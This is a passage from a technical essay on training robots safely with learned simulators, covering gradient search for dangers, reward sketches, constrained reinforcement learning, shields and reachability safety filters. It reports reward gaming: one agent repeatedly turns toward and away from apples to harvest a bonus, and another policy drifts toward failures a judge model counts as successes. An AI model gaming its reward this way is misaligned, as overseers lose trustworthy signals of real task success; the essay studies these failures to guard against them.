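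Online training did surprisingly badly. It added data from the states that gradient search reached but didn't close the gap, whereas adversarial training narrowed it and made the loss visibly smoother. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning reliable. This seems to conflict with the cube experiment, where training on failures helped a lot. Perhaps the cube simulator was wrong about one recognisable event, which new recordings could correct, while the models here had jagged gradients everywhere.

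Adversarial training teaches the model that slightly different states and actions lead to the same outcome. At the edge of a platform, a slight difference decides whether the robot falls, so too much smoothing might hide the danger. These experiments did not test this safety risk, though Agrawal and colleagues did find that large changes to the state could make planning worse.

### Gradients over long rollouts

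A rollout's gradient multiplies the effects of successive steps, so over 100 steps a factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 13,800 and a factor of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.00003.

A tall stack of cups on the robot's tray could produce the larger number. If a small tilt grows by 10% per step, the gradient predicts that an extra thousandth of a degree at the start will become 13.8 degrees by the end. It also predicts that an extra degree will become 13,800 degrees, which is meaningless because the cups will have fallen long before. The gradient is correct only for tiny changes, so an update of ordinary size moves the search to an arbitrary point.

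The robot keeps nine tenths of its speed at each step, so one unit of push changes its speed 100 steps later by only 0.00003. This small gradient is accurate and harmless, since an early push has little effect on the final speed. The push still moves the robot about 10 units further, so a score based on position keeps a useful gradient. Vanishing gradients cause trouble when a small change to an early action does almost nothing but a large change, such as turning into a different corridor, would matter.

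In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a four-legged robot called Ant to walk by passing gradients back through 400 steps of a hand-built simulator. No settings produced a useful policy. Over a few steps, the score changed smoothly with the policy's parameters, but over more steps it became jagged and the variance of the gradients grew exponentially. The gradients stopped exploding when they shrank a random starting policy's parameters to a hundredth of their size, so the policy mattered as well as the simulator.

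Standard remedies helped little. One remedy cuts the chain of gradients every few steps. With short chains, Ant learned to lunge a small distance and stay on its feet. Long chains failed completely, and only a narrow range in between produced walking. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, didn't work at any setting. *PIPPS* (2019) had already explained that clipping may fail because it prevents large steps but can't correct a gradient whose direction has become random.

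Metz and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a simple function:

loss = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The squared term makes a wide valley, and the sine term adds ripples. With w = 100, the ripples have slopes of up to 3.2 in either direction, while the slope of the valley at x = 5 is only 0.1. A gradient taken at a single point therefore mostly measures the ripples. A *black-box* estimate adds random noise to x many times, records the loss each time, and calculates which direction of noise tended to lower it, without using the formula for the slope. If the noise is wider than the ripples, the ripples largely cancel out and the slope of the valley remains.

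Black-box estimates need more samples as the number of inputs grows, but very steep slopes inside the simulator don't distort them in the same way. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't differentiate through the simulator, easily beat every Ant policy that Metz and colleagues trained with gradients from the simulator.

An engineer can check for misleading gradients by calculating them for several almost identical rollouts and repeating the test at different rollout lengths. If the gradients differ widely and grow with each added step, the rollout is too long. If the early actions barely change during a search, their gradients may have vanished.

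### Collisions and other sudden changes

A smooth danger score doesn't help the search if the robot's motion is discontinuous. Suppose the platform is 1 metre high and the score depends only on the robot's final height. The edge is at position 5, and the robot's stopping point is normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so it falls in about 16% of rollouts. Moving the mean forward by 0.1 raises this to about 18%, so driving further is more dangerous.

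The gradients don't show the danger of falling. A tiny extra push leaves the height at 1 metre in every rollout that stays on the platform and at 0 in every rollout that ends on the floor, so all the gradients are zero. Because they are identical, they look reliable. A black-box estimate does detect the danger, because it compares rollouts that end on the floor with rollouts that stay on the platform.

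Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that replacing the jump with a steep slope may not solve this problem. Suppose the height now drops smoothly over one hundredth of a unit around the edge. Only about one rollout in 400 ends on that slope, where the gradient is 100 instead of 0. With 100 rollouts, there is about a 78% chance that none lands there and every gradient is again zero. If one does land there, the estimate is about four times too large. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. The estimate would be right with unlimited samples, but with a realistic number it is wrong even though it looks precise.

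The same pattern appeared in small physics problems. In one, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much spin as possible. The best hits were close to the point where the ball missed the bar, and gradient search went past that point and could not recover. Black-box search settled on a safer hit because some of its random variations missed and lowered the average spin. In a task where one block pushed another, gradient search worked better than black-box search when the contact behaved like a soft spring, but worse when the spring was 100 times stiffer.

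Since each method works better in some places, Suh and colleagues mixed them. A common rule gives the gradient estimate this weight:

weight = variance of sampling estimate / (variance of sampling estimate + variance of gradient estimate)

If the gradient has a variance of 1 and the other estimate has a variance of 9, the gradient gets a weight of 0.9. On the platform, however, the gradients are all zero and so have no variance, and the rule gives this wrong estimate a weight of 1. Suh and colleagues therefore reduced the gradient's weight when the two estimates were too far apart.

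Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*. They confirmed that gradients were biased near true jumps, but found that the earlier safeguard needed a different setting for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. Their replacement test, which worked with one setting throughout, compares the variation in scores to the variation in gradients. If some rollouts end at 1 metre and others at 0, but every gradient is zero, the test detects the mismatch and the search uses sampling alone.

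Standard simulated robots, including Ant, showed little sign of this bias, even with contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer. The main problem was noisy gradients, and applying the simple weighting rule separately at each time step was enough to handle it. Engineers should therefore check for noise first, but bias may matter more in tasks where the hazard is a sudden drop or collision, because these resemble the small physics problems more than walking.

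All of these tests used hand-built simulators. Metz and colleagues note that learned models are often smoother than the systems they imitate. That makes their gradients easier to use, but some of the smoothness may come from blurring the moment of impact, which would replace the gradient problem with an error in the model.

### Searching for the model's failures directly

Engineers can also search for situations where the model predicts badly, before an optimiser exploits them. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *natural-input failure discovery*. The search uses only inputs that the environment accepts, such as starting positions or opening moves, and not altered pixels or impossible states. It runs each input in both the model and the environment, then scores the input by the size of the prediction error.

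Their method, BasinLens, uses no gradients. It fits a statistical surface to the errors measured so far and proposes new inputs where the predicted error is high or uncertain. It also takes the worst inputs and changes one property at a time, such as the block's starting position. In the block-pushing task, each search could test 64 of 12,016 valid starting arrangements. BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for the statistical surface alone and 10.9% for random choice. At that threshold, the lead over the statistical surface alone could be due to chance, but BasinLens found larger errors on average, and that difference was statistically clearer.

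A search that keeps the largest errors will also keep some flukes, so Shi and colleagues retested the results with new random seeds. The 24 cases with complete results had an average error of 1.311, modestly higher than the 1.186 for the default start. In another set of arrangements, they tested close neighbours of the worst inputs. The average error for these neighbours was 1.252, about twice the error around ordinary inputs, so the failures covered small regions, not just isolated points.

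Some of the failures would matter for safety. In a world with two rooms, a different starting position raised the error in the agent's predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels, because the predicted agent stopped while the real one kept moving. Shi and colleagues also found that in 92 of 900 layouts with a gap in a wall, the agent went through the gap but the model predicted it would stay on its original side, so the model would have failed to predict a fall if the gap had been in a railing.

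BasinLens helps most when the inputs have several properties that interact. When only one property varied, the statistical surface did slightly better. On a small grid of combinations, the standard version of BasinLens did slightly worse than random choice, but two variants designed for interactions did much better. In Atari games, where the inputs were mainly short sequences of similar button presses, random choice or the simpler statistical method did best.

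Shi and colleagues also compared two planners that each chose from 16 proposals generated the same way, one ranking them with the model and the other with the true simulator. In the situations where the model had failed, its choices moved the block slightly away from the goal on average, while the simulator's choices covered 44.5% of the distance. But the model's choices were also much worse in ordinary situations, so the gap reflects the model's generally poor quality more than the effect of the failures BasinLens found.

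The method needs a real environment or a trusted simulator to supply the correct outcomes. Where a wrong prediction could cause a real accident, engineers can run it only on harmless inputs or in a hand-built simulator. The inputs it finds don't show how common failures are, because the search deliberately looks for failures.

### False alarms and missed dangers

An optimiser searching for danger favours model errors that make harmless actions look dangerous, so it tends to produce false alarms. A search for a safe plan tends to miss dangers because it favours errors that make dangerous actions look harmless, as with the cube that became attached to the arm.

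A false alarm mostly takes up a person's time. If someone needs 30 seconds to dismiss an impossible clip, 200 of them take 100 minutes. A missed danger can lead to an injury, so it makes sense to set the search to report doubtful cases. But reviewers who see hundreds of impossible clips may start to dismiss real dangers, and an agent trained on false alarms may refuse to go near a charger it could reach safely.

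A gradient search that finds no danger does not show that the model contains none. The search may have started on a flat part of the score, its gradients may have vanished, or it may have stopped at a minor hazard when there was a worse one elsewhere. Random sampling can at least put an upper bound on the accident rate. If 3,000 rollouts drawn independently from the situations the robot will meet contain no accident, the accident rate in the model is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A gradient search gives no such bound because it doesn't sample from those situations. Neither method can find a danger that the model leaves out.

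### A procedure for the search

Engineers can start by keeping the search close to the model's training data. ReQueST's λ term does this by penalising movements that are unlikely under the model. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a stricter version for choosing a robot's actions. The planner samples only plans near the action its usual policy would take, and only in directions that the recorded actions support. This restriction reduced model exploitation but did not eliminate it. The stricter version suits choosing a safe plan, but the λ term is better for finding dangers because that search has to include reckless actions.

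The next step is to train several simulators on the same recordings from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Suppose five of them predict that a plan will stop the platform robot at 3.9, 4.4, 5.6, 3.2 and 4.8, with the edge at 5. The average is 4.38, which looks safe, but one model predicts a fall and the spread is wide. A planner should reject that plan, and a search for danger should show it to a person. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual rewards in a test with short rollouts and replanning at every step, and suggests using several models to reduce exploitation further. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because five networks trained only on successful deliveries may all wrongly predict that a porcelain cup will stay in an open gripper.

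The search should combine gradients with sampling. A practical version draws a few hundred random action sequences, improves the most dangerous ones with gradients over short stretches, and switches to sampling near contacts or wherever the gradients conflict. Psenka and colleagues add random noise to the imagined states so that their planner doesn't get stuck, for example on a straight route through a wall. They also regularly run the planned actions through the model from the true starting state, which brings the plan back to something possible under the model.

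Finally, engineers should replay their findings outside the model that produced them. They can use a hand-built simulator, whose errors are likely to be different, or a real test with a lowered platform and a padded floor. The replay should include new random seeds and slightly different starting positions, as in Shi and colleagues' tests. Engineers should also replay some of the plans that looked safe, because replaying only the plans flagged as dangerous would never reveal a missed danger. If a predicted fall doesn't happen in the second simulator, either simulator could be wrong, so the engineers should keep the case on their list until a recording or a low-stakes test settles it.

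## Training an agent that avoids the dangers found

After finding dangers in the simulator, engineers still have to train the agent to avoid them. They can have people score clips that the simulator generates, train a reward model on the scores and have the agent pick actions that the model scores highly. They can also measure harm separately from reward, set a limit on it and train a policy in the simulator to stay within that limit. In principle, the first approach needs no real accidents, but most methods that use a harm limit have so far needed some.

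### Reward sketches

In the apple task, Rahtz and colleagues had contractors score imagined behaviour by drawing *reward sketches*. A contractor watched a clip of 50 simulated frames, less than a second of game time, and drew a curve whose height gave the score at each frame. Moving the mouse along the drawing area played the clip forwards or backwards, so the contractor could go over the curve several times before submitting it. The instructions fixed the scores for common situations, shown here on a scale from −1 to 1:

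| What the frame shows | Score |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 0.25 |
| An apple close by | 0.5 |
| An apple closer still | 0.75 |
| An apple very close | 1 |
| The agent too close to the edge or to a red block | −1 |

Contractors could not use scores between −1 and 0, so every frame counted as either dangerous or not. If the agent was near both an apple and the edge, the danger took priority.

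The researchers also tried the simpler good, neutral and unsafe labels from the 2019 experiments, where "good" meant that the agent ate an apple. An agent trained on these labels barely ate any apples. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating anything, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch is useful even when the agent eats nothing, because it shows whether the agent is getting closer to an apple.

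In the first round, one contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random actions. The engineers trained a reward model on these sketches, then used gradients to search the simulator for 200 more clips, half with a high predicted reward and half with a low one. Sketching those took another two hours. The sketching took 10 hours in total, far less than the 160 hours spent recording the arena.

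Some sketches contained mistakes, so the researchers trained a small reward model, corrected any mistakes in the sketches it fitted worst, and repeated the process. They also made sure that about 30% of the frames in each training batch showed a nearby hazard and 40% a nearby apple, because uneventful frames would otherwise have dominated.

The reward model scored one picture at a time, so it could not detect that the agent had eaten an apple, which requires information from earlier pictures. An agent that maximised the sketched scores would walk up to an apple and stand in front of it. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted score reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears.

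### Choosing actions by model predictive control

Rahtz and colleagues used *model predictive control*, in which the agent plans in the simulator while it acts, instead of training a policy network. The agent generated 128 random plans of 100 steps each. In each plan, it turned left or right for a random number of steps and then walked forward. The simulator predicted the pictures for each plan, the reward model scored them, and the agent carried out the first 50 steps of the plan with the highest total. It then took in the new real pictures and planned again. The agent sampled plans instead of improving them with gradients because the hand-written bonus is not differentiable.

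This was far too slow for a real robot. With 50 machines sharing the work, an episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes.

The scoring also let the agent trade safety for apples. Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, so a whole plan at the lowest score adds up to about −63, while a bonus of 100 at the 30th step is still worth about 75. A plan in which the agent ate an apple and then walked over the edge could therefore outrank one in which it stayed safe and ate nothing. A plan in which it ate the apple and stayed safe would score higher still, and replanning after 50 steps gave the agent a chance to drop a bad second half. But the method does not rule out a dangerous plan if the reward is large enough.

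### Results for the cliff and the blocks

In the arena with open sides, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, depending on the arena's size. The standard agent fell at least 900 times during training but learned the task better, eating all three apples while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its test episodes, so staying on the platform took some skill.

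ReQueST's falls were all the contractors' own, so more careful contractors would have reduced them. However, the training count leaves out any falls that happened while the researchers were choosing the reward model's settings, and including those would make ReQueST look worse. They chose the settings by running agents in the actual arena, because the model's error on sketches it had not seen was a poor guide to how well the agent would do. They acknowledge that a real project could not do this. The count presumably also leaves out any falls in the runs used to tune the standard agent.

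In the arena with red blocks, only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Once the standard agent had pushed the blocks apart, eating an apple did not change its reward. The ReQueST agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, because its reward came from people's sketches and not from the distance between the blocks. This advantage has little to do with simulation. The ReQueST agent still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other arena, mainly because the smaller arenas left little room to get past them.

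The agent found a way to exploit the hand-written bonus. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the predicted score dropped, then turned back and repeated this, collecting 100 points each time without eating anything. More sketches would not have fixed this, because the mistake was in the bonus rule. Other failures came from the learned parts. In one episode the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. The researchers looked through the plans it had rejected and found one that went to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to the apple in the predicted pictures.

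The experiment does not show how much the gradient search contributed, because the researchers did not compare the 200 optimised clips with 200 more random ones. They trained reward models on smaller samples of the sketches and found that performance levelled off at about 250, but these samples mixed both kinds of clip. The best evidence that optimised queries help is still the Car Racing test by Reddy and colleagues, which used a program as the judge.

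### Setting a limit on expected harm

Engineers can stop the agent from trading harm against reward so freely by giving harm its own number, called a *cost*. For the platform robot, the cost might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) its average total cost. Training then looks for the policy that

maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

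where b is the limit. Researchers call a task of this form a *constrained Markov decision process*. When the training happens in a learned simulator, both averages come from imagined rollouts, so a policy can meet the limit in the simulator and break it in reality.

Most algorithms handle the limit by turning it into a price that adjusts itself:

max over π, min over μ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − μ [J_C(π) − b]

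The weight μ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. It rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Suppose the limit is 0.02 falls per run. A risky route earns a reward of 1.0 with 0.2 falls per run, and a careful route earns 0.9 with 0.01 falls. When the multiplier μ is 0, the risky route scores higher. Each round of training then adds the excess over the limit, 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, to μ. After three rounds μ is 0.54, and the careful route scores higher, by 0.905 to 0.903. Its fall rate is 0.01 below the limit, so μ drops by 0.01 per round, and after two rounds the risky route is ahead again. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) mentions a standard remedy for this kind of oscillation, setting the multiplier with the type of controller that a thermostat uses to keep a steady temperature.

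The limit also applies only to the average, so a limit of 0.02 still allows one fall in 50 runs. That may be fine on a padded floor but unacceptable on a staircase with people on it. Setting b to zero may not prevent such falls. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) notes that as the limit approaches zero, existing methods of this kind often break it anyway or stop completing the task.

### SafeDreamer and its successors

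SafeDreamer adds costs to Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a simulator as they act and practise inside it. One version plans before each action with the cross-entropy method, but changes which sampled action sequences each round keeps. If enough sequences have a predicted cost under the limit, it keeps the most rewarding of those. If too few do, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

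Another version uses the multiplier to train a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations. The finished policy doesn't have to plan, so it can react faster. Huang and colleagues report almost no safety violations on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, push objects or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

Latyshev and colleagues retested SafeDreamer in 2025 against their own method, SPOWL, and a planner with no safety component. All the robots received sensor readings instead of pictures. Each entry gives the average reward per episode and then the average cost, after 5 million steps of training:

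| Task | No safety component | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, easier version | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point robot, goal, harder version | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car, goal | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Ant, goal | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SafeDreamer's zeros are limited evidence of safety, because its robot hardly did the task and so had few chances to hit anything. In the Ant task, it could not start collecting data properly because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and Ant's can end sooner. The comparison may also put SafeDreamer at a disadvantage, since Huang and colleagues designed it partly for tasks with camera images.

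SPOWL does better mainly because it doesn't hold its plans to a fixed limit on violations. Latyshev and colleagues found that a tight limit kept the agent from exploring, so it learned almost nothing, while loosening the limit made violations rise steeply. SPOWL instead trains a cautious policy alongside the planner and accepts a plan only if it is predicted to earn at least as much reward as that policy with no more violations. Otherwise the agent follows the cautious policy. Each plan looks only three steps ahead, and a network estimates what comes later. Without that estimate, a limit of one violation per plan could allow about 70 in a 200-step episode.

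The agents do much more harm during training than their final scores indicate. In the easier goal task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step over the 5 million training steps, for a total of about 66,500. SafeDreamer's total was about 80,000, and the planner with no safety component reached about 257,500. The two safer methods reduced the harm by a factor of three or four, but their agents still learned what to avoid by incurring costs. Latyshev and colleagues call early violations the most notable limitation of their method.

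### Shielding by simulated look-ahead

A *shield* checks what the agent is about to do and takes over if it looks dangerous. Older shields needed a compact, hand-made description of the environment or an accurate simulator. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) used a learned simulator instead. They trained a task policy to score points and a backup policy to avoid violations. Before each action, the agent simulates 512 rollouts of the task policy. If at least 507 of them look safe, the task policy acts; otherwise, the backup policy does.

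Each rollout covers only 15 steps, but some dangers become unavoidable more than 15 steps before the harm occurs. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a conveyor belt five squares long that ends in acid. A robot that looks only two squares ahead doesn't detect the acid until it is already on the belt and can't get off. They therefore trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the cost still to come after the rollout ends. The critic extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds.

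They tested the shield on two Atari games, with a single training run for each entry:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest, but thousands remained in both games. The shield also seems to have helped the agent learn in Assault, perhaps because it stopped the player's gun from overheating. In Seaquest, the best score dropped by 38%. Each game had only one run, so chance may explain some of these changes.

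Some violations were unavoidable because the shield has to learn too. At the start, neither the simulator nor the backup policy had been trained on enough violations to predict or prevent one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that enough rollouts give a good estimate of the probability of staying safe, but their proof assumes that the simulator is correct. They leave the case of a learned simulator for future work.

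### Safety filters inside a model's latent space

A shield that runs the task policy forward finds out what that policy would do. A *safety filter* based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, works out whether any sequence of actions could still prevent a failure. It calculates a value for each state:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows from taking action a in state s, and ℓ(s) is a safety margin, positive in safe states and negative in failures. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can.

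Suppose the platform robot is 0.5 metres from the edge and moving so fast that it needs 0.7 metres to stop. It is still on the platform, so ℓ is 0.5. But even full braking takes it 0.2 metres past the edge, so V is −0.2 and the robot is bound to fall. The filter has to act before V drops below zero, so it lets any policy or human operator drive while V is positive and switches to the action with the highest V when V reaches zero. This interferes less than a shield that reacts to every risky tendency of the task policy, but waiting until the last possible moment leaves little room for error in the simulator.

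When the danger is the edge of a platform, engineers can write ℓ as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to prevent failures that are hard to write down, such as a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. They trained a classifier on labelled pictures of safe and unsafe situations and used its output as ℓ. They then calculated V inside a learned simulator, using its latent states. In one test, they started each imagined rollout from a recorded picture and stopped it after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the training data.

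The safety monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. In a simulated task with objects that could topple, it prevented failures and reduced task completion less than methods that train with a constrained objective did. On a real robot arm, it let a person grasp and pull the bag freely and corrected only the movements that would have spilled the sweets.

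Nakamura and colleagues caution that even if V were calculated perfectly, the filter's guarantee would hold only relative to the data used to train the simulator and the classifier. If the simulator's training data includes no examples of sweets falling out of a bag, V will be positive while they are falling.

Later work makes the filters more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid as input, so a user can change the rule without retraining the filter. During training, the method uses random images from the simulator's data as the situations to avoid. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with filters that use a camera, a laser sensor or both to steer the robot around a bin. A single bin is a simple hazard, but a walking robot is harder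 to stop than an arm bolted to a table.

### Which methods need real violations?

A simulator can let an agent learn to avoid accidents without causing real ones, but the training still needs information about what counts as an accident. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) gets this from recorded driving in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The car's policy then trains on imagined rollouts with predicted costs. This training causes no new accidents, but the predictions can be only as good as the log's record of harmful events.

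| Method | How it learns what harm is | Real violations needed |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | People score imagined clips. | None, if people can recognise danger from near misses |
| SafeDreamer and SPOWL | The environment reports a cost after each step. | Yes; the agent causes them while it learns |
| Shielding | Experts write rules that label each state the agent reaches. | Yes, though fewer than without the shield |
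| Latent safety filters | People or programs label safe and unsafe pictures. | Yes, but people can stage them in advance with harmless objects |
| VLM-SAFE | A log records a cost for each step. | Only those already in the log |

Combining methods could remove some of these requirements. The classifier in a latent safety filter needs unsafe examples, but people could in principle label imagined ones, as they do in ReQueST. The filter would then enforce their judgments as a limit instead of weighing them against the reward for collecting apples. None of these experiments tested that combination.

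### Prophet: practising inside generated video

Robotics researchers now train policies inside video models. The clearest example is Prophet, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 31 million robot trajectories and described in November 2025. Prophet receives each movement as a set of numbers. Where the camera's position is known, it also receives a drawing of where the gripper should appear in the picture. It keeps the last 60 frames in memory so that objects don't change shape as the video goes on.

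Training starts with a policy that has already learned the task by imitation, and then repeats this loop:

1. The policy looks at a picture and an instruction, and outputs a short series of movements.
2. Prophet generates the video that should follow, and its last frame becomes the policy's next picture. This continues until the attempt ends.
3. A vision-language model looks at 20 frames of the finished video and decides whether the robot succeeded. It does this five times, and the majority decision becomes the reward, 1 or 0.
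4. The algorithm compares attempts at the same task, and makes the movements in the better ones more likely and the movements in the worse ones less likely.

In the last step, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing, so a simulator that shows every attempt succeeding would be useless for this training, even if its images were perfectly realistic.

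Zhang and colleagues also had to correct an imbalance in the gradients. Their policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. The last steps have the least noise and give the largest gradients. They balanced the gradients by weighting each step roughly by its noise level. With this weighting, the policy reached its best result after 119 updates instead of 409 in one set of tasks in a hand-built simulator.

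For the real-robot test, they recorded 200 demonstrations of each of four tasks: putting a bottle in a box, a cube in a bowl and a bowl on a plate, and pulling a tissue from its box. They trained three policies by imitation and adapted Prophet to the same setting. Each policy then practised in Prophet for 100 updates per task, starting from just 20 pictures. The table shows success rates on the real robot, with 240 attempts per entry:

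| Policy | After imitation | After practice in Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| Pi0.5 | 52.1% | 82.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 35.4% | 62.9% |

These are large gains from practice that involved no real robot. The tissue task is especially interesting because hand-built simulators handle soft materials badly. Pi0.5's success rate on that task doubled from 33% to 67%.

A good hand-built simulator still works better where one exists. On the LIBERO tasks, VLA-Adapter improved from 79.9% to 84.5% with practice in Prophet, and to 90.1% with practice in the hand-built simulator used for the final test. The policy trained in the hand-built simulator had up to 500 updates instead of 100, so the gap somewhat overstates Prophet's disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that build up over long videos and to mistakes by the model that judges success.

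The results measure task success, not safety. In the tissue task, the judge is instructed to check only whether the gripper took hold of a tissue and pulled it out, so an attempt that also knocked a glass off the table could count as a success. Engineers could instruct the judge to check for harm too, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the judge would detect it or whether Prophet would show it.

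### Prophet's imagined failures

Prophet can show at least some failures. Zhang and colleagues adapted one version using only successful demonstrations, and it still generated videos in which the gripper stopped short of an object or drifted away after touching it. This seems to conflict with Yang, Shen and colleagues' finding in MiraBench that training on successes made a robot model worse at showing failures. Prophet may have kept what it learned about failure from its much broader first stage of training. But the evidence consists of selected videos, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often Prophet shows a failure when the real robot would fail, which MiraBench measures.

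While recording the demonstrations used to train Prophet, people sometimes reached in and adjusted an object's position, and Prophet learned to move objects the same way in the videos it generated. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of how faithfully the model reproduces its data. For safety training it is an error, because the policy might learn to rely on adjustments that no one will make in real use.

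Imagined failures were also poor training material for the judge. The researchers altered successful movements to create failures and trained a judge on the resulting videos. It learned to recognise the style of the altered videos rather than task failure, so they went back to a general-purpose model with written instructions.

The judge can go wrong during training even when the simulator is perfect. In a test in a hand-built simulator, the policy's real success rate rose from about 55% to 70% over the first 300 or so updates and then declined, while the judge kept reporting success. The policy had drifted towards failures that the judge counted as successes. Stopping after 200 updates avoided the problem, but the researchers could detect the decline only because the simulator recorded the true results.

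They concluded that a judge should above all recognise nearly every real success, even if it also accepts some failures. A judge that missed 20 to 30% of successes gave the policy too little to learn from. For safety the priority is probably the opposite, because accepting a dangerous attempt is worse than rejecting a safe one.

Training can also concentrate on the situations where a policy does badly. In a carrot-moving task, Zhang and colleagues started each round of practice from scenes where the policy had received low rewards. The success rate rose from 29.2% after imitation learning to 43.0%, 45.8% and finally 54.2%. The same procedure could start from dangerous scenes found by a gradient search, if the simulator predicts them correctly.

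### Imitation and offline reinforcement learning

Anyone with enough recordings to train a simulator could also use them to train a policy directly. *Imitation learning*, which trains the policy to copy what people did in each situation, is simpler, needs less data and causes no accidents during training.

The main weakness of imitation is that an agent rarely does better than the people it copies. Rahtz and colleagues argue that an agent trained in a simulator can outperform the people who made the recordings, even if those people weren't doing the task. They did not test this, and their agent ate fewer apples than the standard one, but Prophet provides some evidence for it. In every demonstration of the bowl task, the robot grasped the bowl from the left. After practice in Prophet, the Pi0.5 policy reliably grasped it from the right, and its success rate rose from 52% to 83%. Imitation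 had left the policy with a very small chance of trying the right side, and practice increased that chance because grasping from the right worked.

That is good for performance but complicates safety. When a policy copies careful people, its intended behaviour is at least something people have done safely, whereas nobody has checked a grasp that was never demonstrated. Small errors can still take an imitating policy into situations its demonstrations never covered, where it has no example of how to recover. One compromise, based on Nakamura and colleagues' filter, is to keep the imitated policy and use the simulator only to block its dangerous actions.

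*Offline reinforcement learning* also learns from a fixed set of recordings, but it uses rewards to identify which recorded actions were better than others. In the apple task, the environment provides no trustworthy reward, so people would have to sketch rewards for the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to use annotators' time less efficiently, since people could judge only what the contractors did. Careful contractors never walk over the edge, so the algorithm would have to estimate the value of doing so without examples. The simulator contains no more information about the arena than the recordings do, but it lets engineers generate situations that nobody recorded, such as an approach to the edge, and ask people to judge them.

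Zhang and colleagues raise a related problem for robots. As a policy changes, it makes new mistakes, and fixed recordings don't show the consequences of those mistakes. A simulator can predict the consequences, though less reliably as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that without a simulator, an offline agent may have to run in the real world before anyone can estimate how safe it is. They would have liked to compare ReQueST with an agent that learns its safety limit from people instead of from a written rule, but they expected that agent to pose the same difficulty. An agent can be tested in a learned simulator first, but theirs was not accurate enough. Its long rollouts lost coherence well before the end of an episode, so they had to evaluate the finished agent in the arena itself.

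## Judging whether the simulator can support a safety decision

Running a finished policy in a learned simulator is an attractive way to check it before deployment, because nobody gets hurt. Rahtz and colleagues found their own simulators too weak for this and thought it would require better video generation. Much better generators now exist, and some rank policies well, but they are less reliable at predicting how a policy will fail, which matters more for a safety decision.

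### Why realistic video and low error are not enough

A simulator can produce realistic video or have a low average prediction error and still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose a robot moves along a platform whose edge is at position 5, and engineers test two simulators against ten recorded runs. In nine runs the robot stopped at 3, and in the tenth it reached 5.1 and fell. Simulator A is off by 0.01 in each safe run but predicts 4.9 for the tenth, so it misses the fall. Simulator B predicts 5.05 for the tenth run and so predicts the fall, but it is off by 0.5 in each safe run, which makes its average error about 16 times as large as A's.

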